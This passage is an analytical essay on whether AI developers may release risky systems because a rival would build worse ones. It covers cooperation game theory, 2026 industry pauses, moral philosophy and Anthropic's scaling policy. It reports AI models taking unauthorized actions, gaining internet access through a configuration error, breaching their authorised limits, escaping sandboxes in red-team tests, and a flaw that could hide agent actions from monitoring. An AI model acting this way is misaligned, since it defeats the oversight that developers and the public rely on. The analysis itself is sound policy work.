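An agreement with the rival doesn't have to be very reliable to be better than a release. Suppose the rival builds nothing if it keeps its word, and otherwise builds with the usual 80% probability. If the engineers hold back, the total risk is below 19.25% as long as the agreement has at least about a one in five chance of holding. This assumes that a failed agreement leaves the engineers no worse off than if they had never tried.

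Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treated careful development as a collective action problem. Companies might all prefer to take more care, yet each fears losing out if it does so alone. All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and they identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- **High trust:** each company expects the others to cooperate.
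- **Shared upside:** all of them gain a lot if they all cooperate.
- **Low exposure:** a company doesn't lose much if it cooperates and the others don't.
- **Low advantage:** a company doesn't gain much by letting the others down.
- **Shared downside:** all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

Suppose two companies each get 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company then does better by racing whatever the other does, so even complete trust wouldn't remove the incentive to race.

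If inspectors would catch a cheating company early enough to reduce its gain from 4 to 2, restraint becomes the better choice for a company that is more than 50% sure the other will also hold back. If a company that holds back alone can also catch up quickly, so that being left behind is worth 0.5, it needs to be only about 33% sure. Inspections and a quick way out of the agreement can therefore partly make up for a lack of trust.

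Askell and colleagues also did not assume that being first is always valuable, since a follower can learn from the leader's work. If this is true of AI, careful companies have less to fear from waiting. The researchers suggested correcting harmful misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening companies to more oversight and rewarding those that meet higher standards.

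Companies could agree to deploy whichever of their systems proves safest. The two forecasters who commented on Magma proposed this partly because luck in training can leave the more careful company with the more dangerous system. Suppose two equally careful companies each have a 90% chance of building a system with a 2% risk and a 10% chance of building one with a 32% risk. Deploying either company's system untested carries an average risk of 5%. If tests can tell the two kinds of system apart, and the companies' luck is independent, deploying the safer system cuts the average risk to 2.3%.

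The engineers would gain much more from such a pact, because it would stop the rival from deploying a second system. Even if they always deployed their own, the total risk would be 5% instead of 19.25%. But a rival that expects to lose the contest might not agree without a guaranteed share of the profits, and both sides would have to accept the same tests before knowing the results. The forecasters also worried that the prestige of deploying such a system would be hard for either the winner or the loser to resist.

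### Pausing first and seeing who follows

A company can also pause without an agreement and resume if nobody joins in. Irving (2026) defended this option in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* against the blogger Scott Alexander, who he thought had attacked a much cruder version. In Irving's version, a leading company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them.

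The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with other developers. It can then work with them to adapt the definition. The company will resume if the others carry on, which limits what it can lose. Askell and colleagues recommended this kind of low exposure.

In the timing example, a three-month trial pause before release lowers the total risk from 20% to 14.5%, even if no other developer pauses. The case for pausing is weaker for a company that is already very safe or whose rival is about to finish.

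A company could instead promise to pause only when others do. This sounds easier to agree to, since the company gives up nothing until then. Irving disputed that it is always easier, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what other companies are doing and why. A competitor might announce a pause but continue in private, or stop because its computers had failed. Companies don't usually base large decisions on such evidence. His own proposal has the same problem, because somebody still has to decide whether others have followed.

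### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused several times in 2026, mostly after their own agents had done things they shouldn't. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
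| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, with some of the training still paused in September |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks |

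Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that most of the training Anthropic paused in the summer had resumed by the start of September, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had endorsed, within hours of its publication, a public letter about pacing AI development, and that some people in the industry credited the letter for the pauses. One popular commentator suggested pausing before an accident next time.

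In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), former OpenAI board member Helen Toner described pacing as taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed length of delay. This fits the timing example, in which the right delay depends on how quickly safety improves. Outsiders can therefore learn little from whether a pause lasts two weeks or two months until they know what the company was trying to fix.

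OpenAI's September pause led to specific repairs. The company paused training after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to escape its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October.

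Some questions remained after the eleven days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research later disclosed further weaknesses that a review had found earlier in the year, one of which could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes.

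The shelved release is the closest of these cases to the engineers' choice. At the end of September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI could have argued that a less careful company would soon release something worse, but it held the model back. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, though, so it had less to lose by waiting than a company with nothing to sell.

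### Proposals to slow everyone down

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He thought that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee.
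2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the evaluators would increase trust and make it harder to benefit from cheating.

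In 2023 he saw little point in a pause, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he thought that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. The companies' actual pauses lasted only days or weeks.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise about evaluators. *Sam Altman urges caution on AI* (Raj, 2026) quotes him as saying that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He also said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any training run likely to make a model much more capable. Trump accepted that there might be some guardrails but wanted to stay ahead of China. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping had called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

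Critics at home objected that the companies would benefit. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it and asked why the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that expensive rules would keep new companies out. It also questioned the evaluators' independence, since Anthropic was paying one of them, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

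These are good reasons to want someone else to write and enforce the rules. Slowing down could still reduce the risk, though, because a rule can be both profitable for Anthropic and useful to everyone. Competition law is also a practical obstacle, because it generally discourages rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. By November lawyers were offering advice on the problem in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

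The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, avoided some of this difficulty by involving the government. The Associated Press reported that the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, however, so a company that broke its promises would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no legal penalty.

### What followed by December

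On 30 November both companies published new proposals. OpenAI suggested that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It wanted to measure capability partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The requirements for the first threshold would depend on whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI also published its own perplexity record, although it considered this commercially sensitive.

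Such thresholds would let a company move quickly if its safety work was going well and hold it back if not. They are also easier to defend than a pause of arbitrary length. Perplexity is a number companies can compare, but they would also need to agree on how well they can monitor a system, which is much harder to measure.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's "race to the top" doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admitted that a company can lead by example more effectively when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Anthropic therefore faces much the same problem as the engineers, even if it describes its aim differently.

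Amodei called for a law with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on AI improving itself, and a general rule on pace. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the limit would begin with a 60- to 90-day wait before a much more capable model could help develop later models, except in safety work. Anthropic adopted a voluntary 14-day version, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

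Unlike the earlier pauses, the six-week delay wasn't a response to a particular incident, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment, and was moving more than 100 technical staff off capabilities work. In the timing example, a six-week wait would cut the total risk from 20% to 16.7%, nearly half the reduction that the best wait achieves. Whether Anthropic's delay does comparable good depends on what those staff accomplish.

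thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was disappointed with the result so far. The companies had let evaluators in but had given them less than the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei still considered a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and gave the danger of authoritarian states getting there first as one reason. That reason has no force against a pause that those states also observe, but he also cited AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely.

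### Whether rivals took advantage

OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, during the pause, but it must have trained the model earlier, so the release date isn't evidence that it exploited the pause. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists three more launches in early October, including one by OpenAI.

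The lags described earlier weakly suggest that others got closer, since Moonshot's fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But two models are very little evidence of a trend, and copying is as plausible an explanation for the change as the pauses.

The pauses were probably too short to be much evidence either way. At the 3% monthly rate in the timing example, a rival has about a 1% chance of finishing during an 11-day pause. OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their work in the same summer, so neither had much opportunity to gain on the other. Both kept selling frontier models throughout the autumn, as the Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* noted, so customers had little reason to leave.

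Anthropic's delay until January is a better test because it is longer and postpones a new generation of models. If rivals start their own training earlier, the fear of being overtaken will look more reasonable, and if they delay too, Irving's sort of pause will look more promising. In a post on the day of the announcement, OpenAI called for shared standards but did not announce a matching delay. According to Diario TI, Amodei described Anthropic's measures as experiments and said that the delay might grow longer.

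## Moral objections to "someone worse would do it"

Suppose the engineers are right that releasing their system would cut the risk of catastrophe from 24% to 19.25%, and that they have no better option. According to premise 7, they may then release it. Someone could accept these numbers and still object that the engineers shouldn't do something that might kill everyone, whatever their rival is about to do.

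### George and the weapons laboratory

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this dispute in his half of *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but he is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples who would probably push the research along faster.

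A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong and traced it to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which holds that we are just as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, have to accept this doctrine because on their view it makes no difference who brings an outcome about.

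The doctrine leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own acts. George's opposition to these weapons may be one of the convictions that give his life meaning. Williams wrote that telling him to set it aside because another man's enthusiasm has changed the calculation is an attack on his integrity.

Williams thought it could be right to do harm to prevent more of it. In his second example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably, though not obviously, right that Jim should shoot. But if Jim refuses, he doesn't make the soldiers fire, and a captain who told him "you leave me with no alternative" would be lying. Similarly, if the engineers hold back and the rival builds a system that destroys the world, the rival did it, although the engineers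 should have taken that danger into account.

One can quantify this idea. An engineer who thinks causing a catastrophe is twice as bad as letting a rival cause one should not release the system, by the same calculation as for failures of different size. So even a modest preference for not doing the killing oneself reverses the engineers' decision. Williams would probably have disliked this calculation, since he didn't want George's convictions to become one more quantity to add in.

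### Clean hands at other people's expense

Jonathan Glover defended the other side in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He imagined a scientist who works on chemical weapons and says, truthfully, that somebody else would do the work if he didn't. A hired killer or a gas chamber guard could give the same excuse, since somebody will always take those jobs too. Most of us don't take the excuse very seriously, but a consequentialist finds it hard to refute.

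Glover answered the scientist's argument by looking for consequences that the scientist had left out. If the scientist refuses the job, he can look for more useful research, which his replacement might never have done. Accepting it would make weapons work a little more respectable among his colleagues, while refusing on principle would make it a little less respectable and leave him free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job intending to work as slowly as he can, he will have to lie every day and may find it hard not to lie in the rest of his life.

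The effect on respectability may be larger for the engineers than for a lone chemist. If the company with the best reputation for safety releases a system that it thinks has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, other companies will find it easier to defend doing the same. The engineers' calculation omits this effect unless they include it in their guesses about how others will respond.

Glover admitted that such effects won't always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects may do more good by taking the job. Glover considered whether the scientist should still refuse, on a principle taken from Alexander Solzhenitsyn: lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. Glover thought that following this principle keeps a person's hands clean, but that other people will probably suffer for it. If Jim said he couldn't bring himself to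 shoot, we might admire the good trait that stopped him, even though it had too strong a hold on him. We would admire him less if he said he had read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must keep his integrity, even though shooting would save nineteen lives.

The argument from integrity also fits a company poorly. George would have to give up a conviction to take the job, whereas a company founded to build powerful AI can accept the expected-value argument and do what it always wanted to do. The argument from integrity fits an individual engineer better, particularly one who joined to make AI safer and now has to help launch something dangerous.

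### More than filling a vacancy

"Someone worse would do it" is a much stronger argument in George's case than in the engineers' case. The laboratory has one job, so if George takes it, the zealot can't. In his case, c is 100% and d is 0. The engineers' rival can still build its system after their release, and they think there is a 50% chance it will.

Jim has an even better excuse, because the villager he shoots would have died anyway. The engineers can't say that about everyone their system might kill. On their guesses, releasing the system prevents a catastrophe in 8.55% of cases (0.30 × 0.30 × 0.95) and causes one that would not otherwise have happened in another 3.8% (0.05 × 0.76). Release therefore lowers the total risk by 4.75 percentage points.

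Politicians use a similar excuse when they sell weapons to oppressive governments. They say the victims will be no worse off, presumably because those governments could buy weapons elsewhere. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen called this the "inconsequence argument" and replied that the sales often do make the victims worse off. Extra weapons add to those already there, just as an extra AI system adds to those already released.

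Williams warned that examples like his cut off other courses of action and leave out how the person got into the situation. Both warnings apply to the engineers, who have alternatives that George lacked and who helped create their own predicament. A company that has spent years showing how profitable powerful AI can be may be part of the reason it has a rival.

### Risks that nobody agreed to

In Häggström's story of the taxi and the opening bridge, the driver at least asks his passengers before he jumps. Häggström compared him with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was still unreleased when he wrote, and he conceded three differences:

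- The passengers know that the chance of a crash is 1%, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for a new AI model.
- The stakes are far larger on both sides. A new model might do much more good than saving five minutes, but it could kill eight billion people instead of four.
- The driver asks permission, and Altman had asked few or perhaps none of the people whose lives he might be risking.

Häggström thought that all three differences gave Altman more reason for restraint than the driver. The second supports this less clearly than the others, because the benefits grow as well as the losses. For the release argument, the most important difference is that the taxi is in no danger if it stays where it is. If a runaway lorry were coming up behind it, with a 24% chance of killing everyone inside, and jumping would reduce the total risk to 19.25%, most passengers would tell the driver to jump, though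 they might still be angry if he had time to ask them and didn't.

A surgeon faces something like this when an unconscious patient arrives in an emergency. If the patient has a 24% chance of dying without an operation and a 19.25% chance with it, few people would blame the surgeon for operating, even though the operation might kill the patient. But the surgeon may go ahead without consent only because the patient can't answer and would probably say yes. If the patient is awake and refuses, the surgeon may not operate, even if the refusal is unwise.

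Unlike an unconscious patient, the people the engineers would put at risk can be asked for their consent, and an eight-month lead is long enough to ask. The engineers also expect to make money from the release, so they aren't the best people to guess what those at risk would want.

Häggström doubted that the medical idea of informed consent could be extended to a risk affecting everyone on Earth. If every person had a veto, no large project would go ahead. Without a veto, some people would bear the risk with no right to opt out, and it would be wrong to call that informed consent. He wanted democratic consent from the whole population instead, through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He saw no sign that either condition was being met.

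There are weaker kinds of authorisation, and some of them don't amount to much.

| Possible authorisation | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Customers accept the terms of use | The agreement of everyone who isn't a customer |
| A government knows about the release and does nothing | Any actual decision, and perhaps any knowledge of the 5% |
| A government sees the risk estimate and approves the release | The agreement of people in other countries |
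| Many governments approve it together | Speed, and the agreement of people whose governments don't represent them |

The third is imperfect but feasible. The engineers could tell a government that they estimate the risk at 5%, explain why, and ask for permission. If their company would rather not publish that estimate, it can hardly claim that people would accept the risk if they knew about it.

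The engineers can fairly reply that nobody agreed to the rival's risk either, and that everyone faces a 24% risk if the engineers hold back. Releasing their system lowers the total risk for every person alive, so everyone who believes the numbers has a reason to agree to it. If the objection is only that people face a danger they didn't choose, release reduces that danger. The objection must therefore be about who imposes the danger, which returns to Williams's point about our own acts.

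But people would have to believe the numbers, which come from the company that wants to launch. They might also say no. Häggström cited polls suggesting that most people in the West would like to slow the race to superintelligence, but the respondents may not have been thinking of a case in which the race carries on regardless. The engineers therefore can't infer from the polls what the answer would be.

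### Is expected value the right rule?

Häggström had doubts about expected value even though it seemed to support him. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, which is a lot for one product. But if we count the 10 million billion people who might live on Earth in future, the same tiny chance brings the expected toll to 10 billion. On some larger estimates of the future population, a person would hardly dare cross the street, because any small act might start a chain of events ending in disaster. This is close to Pascal's Wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to bet on God however unlikely God is. He therefore wouldn't condemn a release because of such a calculation alone.

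That problem barely affects the engineers, because 5% and 24% aren't tiny. They can also answer the objection that an average seems a poor guide when humanity can't try again after a catastrophe. They are only comparing chances of catastrophe, and someone who gets only one try has no reason to prefer the higher chance.

The chances are also guesses, which is more troubling. A cautious person might compare the options using the worst plausible figures, but this rule can favour either option, depending on which doubts they include. Suppose the engineers' own risk could be as high as 15% and the rival's as high as 50%. Holding back then carries a 40% risk and releasing about 36%, so the rule favours release. If the engineers also admit that their release might not deter the rival at all, the worst-case risk of releasing rises to 49%, and the rule favours holding back.

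The engineers cannot rule out an irreversible loss by doing nothing, since a catastrophe caused by the rival would be just as permanent. Anyone who says "when in doubt, don't" has to explain why the doubt applies to the engineers' system but not to the rival's.

Häggström wanted developers to prove before deployment that the risk from their systems was small. On that rule a 5% risk fails, whatever the rival is doing. He compared today's companies with the Manhattan Project, whose physicists looked into whether the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that it was very unlikely, but their report ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The test went ahead in July 1945. (Germany, the rival whose bomb they had feared, had surrendered two months earlier.)

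Like the high bar discussed earlier, this rule would block some releases that lower the total risk. But it also makes it harder for a company to excuse its own system by making alarming guesses about another developer's.

### If every developer reasoned this way

An old reply to "someone else will do it" is "what if everyone thought like that?" Suppose five careful developers each release a system with a 5% risk because they fear the same rival. Their systems carry a combined risk of 22.6%, nearly as much as the 24% risk they were trying to reduce. If the rival still has a 50% chance of building its system, the total risk is about 34%.

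Glover thought this test was weak. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he pointed out that its answer depends on how the act is described. It would be terrible if every biologist worked on weapons, but the scientist's excuse applies only when someone equally well qualified would otherwise take the job. If every biologist in that position took it, the weapons would be no worse. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description, however, can give disastrous advice. A country in a nuclear standoff might conclude that it should disarm because the world would be better if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country did.

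The engineers can make a similar reply. If every developer released only when doing so actually lowered the total risk, the five wouldn't all release. After the first release, the total risk is 19.25%. A second developer could lower it only by cutting the rival's chance of building from 50% to below about 35%. Each further release has to achieve more than it would have had to if nobody had released yet, so the releases soon stop.

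But real developers can act only on what they believe. If each believes it is the careful one, or they all decide in the same week, all five will release. The objection is therefore weak against a correct calculation but much stronger against the rule that companies would actually follow. They would do better to agree on the order among themselves, or let someone else set it.

Another objection is that the release may be unfair. Glover accepted that it is unfair to stop pushing a car when others are pushing, because they then have to push harder. But he saw nothing unfair in staying at home on election day when one's party is certain to win, since this makes no extra work for other voters. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a teaching summary of the essay, notes that people who care about fairness may think it wrong not to do one's share even when this burdens nobody. The engineers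 don't need to settle that. If four other developers are making sacrifices to hold back, a release by the fifth is like ceasing to push the car, because it makes their restraint less useful and harder to keep up.

Häggström thought that "someone else will" helps explain why companies race, along with market pressure and their belief that they should be the ones to win, but that it doesn't excuse them. He compared the combination of that logic and market pressure to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma.

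### Joining, staying and leaving

The George case fits an employee better than a company, because a company that loses a researcher can usually hire another. The problem reached a large audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune (2026) reported that his post passed 150 million views within days. He said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

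He gave fuller reasons in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that pressure to race would make companies cut corners. He also thought there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. In the engineers' terms, he suspected that people inside such companies set c and q too high. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI.

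Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him about the danger and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the responses to the resignation more shocking than the resignation itself. A person could consistently believe that AI is very dangerous and that it would be more dangerous without Anthropic, though it does sound strange to hold the first belief and keep working there.

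Anthropic had made that case in June, saying it would be good to slow down AI's ability to improve itself, but not if this let "the least cautious actors" catch up. The columnist Parmy Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, called this argument unfalsifiable and circular. She asked why an intelligence explosion would be any safer if it started at Anthropic, and concluded that by this logic nothing could make the company stop.

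Olson's question is a good one, and it amounts to a request for evidence on premise 3. But the argument is falsifiable, because it fails if the company's own risk is too high or if its releases don't change what rivals do. A company could answer her by saying in advance what evidence on either point would make it stop. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by six weeks, which counts somewhat against her conclusion, though the delay is short.

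Others have chosen to join AI companies, including the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote an essay about his decision to join Anthropic. Somebody who joins such a company to work on safety can offer a defence that George couldn't, because safety research may reduce the risk the company itself creates, whereas the most George could do was make weapons slowly. The obvious worry is that admired safety researchers make the company more respectable. This makes it easier for the company to hire, raise money and reassure governments, and it may release more dangerous systems as a result.

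An employee might reply that one person among thousands makes no noticeable difference. Glover imagined a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, yet the villagers all go hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the whole harm, even if nobody could detect that share by itself.

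A small share of a very large harm can still be a large harm. If 1,000 employees together raise the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point, and it would kill eight billion people, each one's share is 80,000 expected deaths. If they instead lower the chance by a point, each can take credit for saving 80,000 expected lives. If someone equally good would otherwise have filled the job, the credit or blame for taking it is much smaller.

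Anthropic can presumably replace Coxon, so his departure will matter mainly for its effect on other people. Glover expected a refusal to have much influence only if it came from someone like Bertrand Russell, and Coxon did not have that stature. But Glover also described "spirals", in which each person who acts makes others more likely to act, as when a small party's votes persuade new voters that it can win. Resignations could spread in the same way. It is too early to say whether they are, although another article in Fortune (2026) counted this as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement from the leading companies since 2023.

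One of the others was the open letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,100 employees asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Signing it let people object without giving up their jobs or their influence. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. They could presumably have slowed their own companies without government action, but perhaps not their rivals.

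## The argument in companies' safety policies

AI companies' safety policies include the same worry, that a company can slow itself but not its rivals. Some contain a competitor clause, which lets a company's requirements for its own models depend on what other developers do. A company with such a clause can reuse the engineers' argument for every new model.

### Anthropic's bet and its promise to pause

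Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, believes that AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, yet builds it anyway. Lawfare quotes the company calling this "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to developers who care less about safety.

Anthropic's bet covers the first two premises of the release argument, that other developers will build powerful AI and that their systems will be more dangerous. It omits the premise that Anthropic's releases change what those developers do. If powerful AI is coming regardless, the most Anthropic can do is make other developers' systems less dangerous. The bet is also little help in deciding whether to release a particular model, since Anthropic could be right to work at the frontier and still be wrong to release its next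 system.

In September 2023 Anthropic limited how far it would act on this argument with its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the original promise "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risks acceptably low. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. The company had to delay any model whose required safeguards weren't ready.

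In the engineers' terms, that promise limited only p, the risk from their own system. If 5% was too high, they couldn't release it, however reckless the rival was.

A footnote in the October 2024 version of the policy added an exception to this promise. Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate it.

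### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) moved this argument from a footnote to the introduction and described a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went on without strong ones, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moved, and the careful one could no longer study the safety of the latest systems. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

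A pause could make the world less safe. On the engineers' figures, it would if going ahead cut the rival's chance of building from 80% to below 67%, or made the rival's system sufficiently safer. Anthropic didn't estimate either effect. Its point about safety research is a better reason to keep building models than to release them, because researchers can study a model that nobody else is using. But they need money, and most of it comes from customers.

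Anthropic (2026) gave three more practical reasons in a post announcing the change. One was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act.

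Governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it would need later might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited RAND's statement that the top level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. It could have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels to be easy to reach, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

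Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What AI can do | What Anthropic plans to do alone | What it recommends for every leading developer |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current filters, access controls and security | Argue convincingly that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
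| Replace the rare experts needed to create new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise governments on the worst threats | Make the same case for well-funded teams, probably with security one level below RAND's top level |
| Sabotage important work if it has the wrong goals | Report on its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | Argue convincingly that AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
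| Automate AI research or speed it up dramatically | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' goals and publish reviewed reports | Show that neither hostile states, nor malicious insiders, nor the AI itself are likely to cause a catastrophe |

The middle column mostly lists work that Anthropic will do, while the last column describes how safe the results should be. A company can complete all the work and still have a dangerous model. Anthropic expects to meet its own industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but doesn't guarantee that it will. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk, but says it can't guarantee by itself that such advanced AI will be safe.

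Anthropic set itself the demanding goal of becoming better at finding ways around its own biological weapons filters than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, using an automated system, though Anthropic itself judged whether the goal had been met.

### When Anthropic would still delay

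An appendix to the policy sets out three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them can require a delay, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

- **Anthropic is in the lead.** If it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The duty ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
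- **Every competitor is careful.** If there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it for similar effort or cost, it will try hard to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The first two commitments leave a large gap because neither applies when a few competitors are close behind and one of them is careless. The engineers are in this situation, since they expect their rival to finish within eight months and so can hardly claim clear evidence that nobody will.

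The gap matters because even a company with competitors close behind may lower the total risk by waiting. In the earlier timing example, the rival had about a one in six chance of finishing within six months. That isn't clear evidence of a safe lead, so the policy might not require a delay, yet a seven-month wait would have cut the total risk from 20% to 12.6%.

The commitment about careful competitors is also hard to trigger because it requires evidence about all of them. If each of five competitors has an independent 80% chance of making a convincing safety case, all five will do so only about a third of the time. If every company adopted the same commitment, it would require them to stay careful once they all were. But it wouldn't require any of them to change if they were all careless, so some company would have to improve first for a different reason.

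The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. Under the written policy, Anthropic's commitment to delay ends earlier, when a competitor is likely to develop such a model soon.

However, Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, which version 3.1 of its policy made clearer in April (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the commitments don't cover. This leaves the decision to the company's judgement, which the original promise was meant to constrain.

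### Marginal risk as a reason to go ahead

Anthropic also set rules for using the release argument openly. It must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but partly justifies going ahead by pointing to other developers, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. It must also explain how much this comparison mattered to its decision, its models' benefits, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

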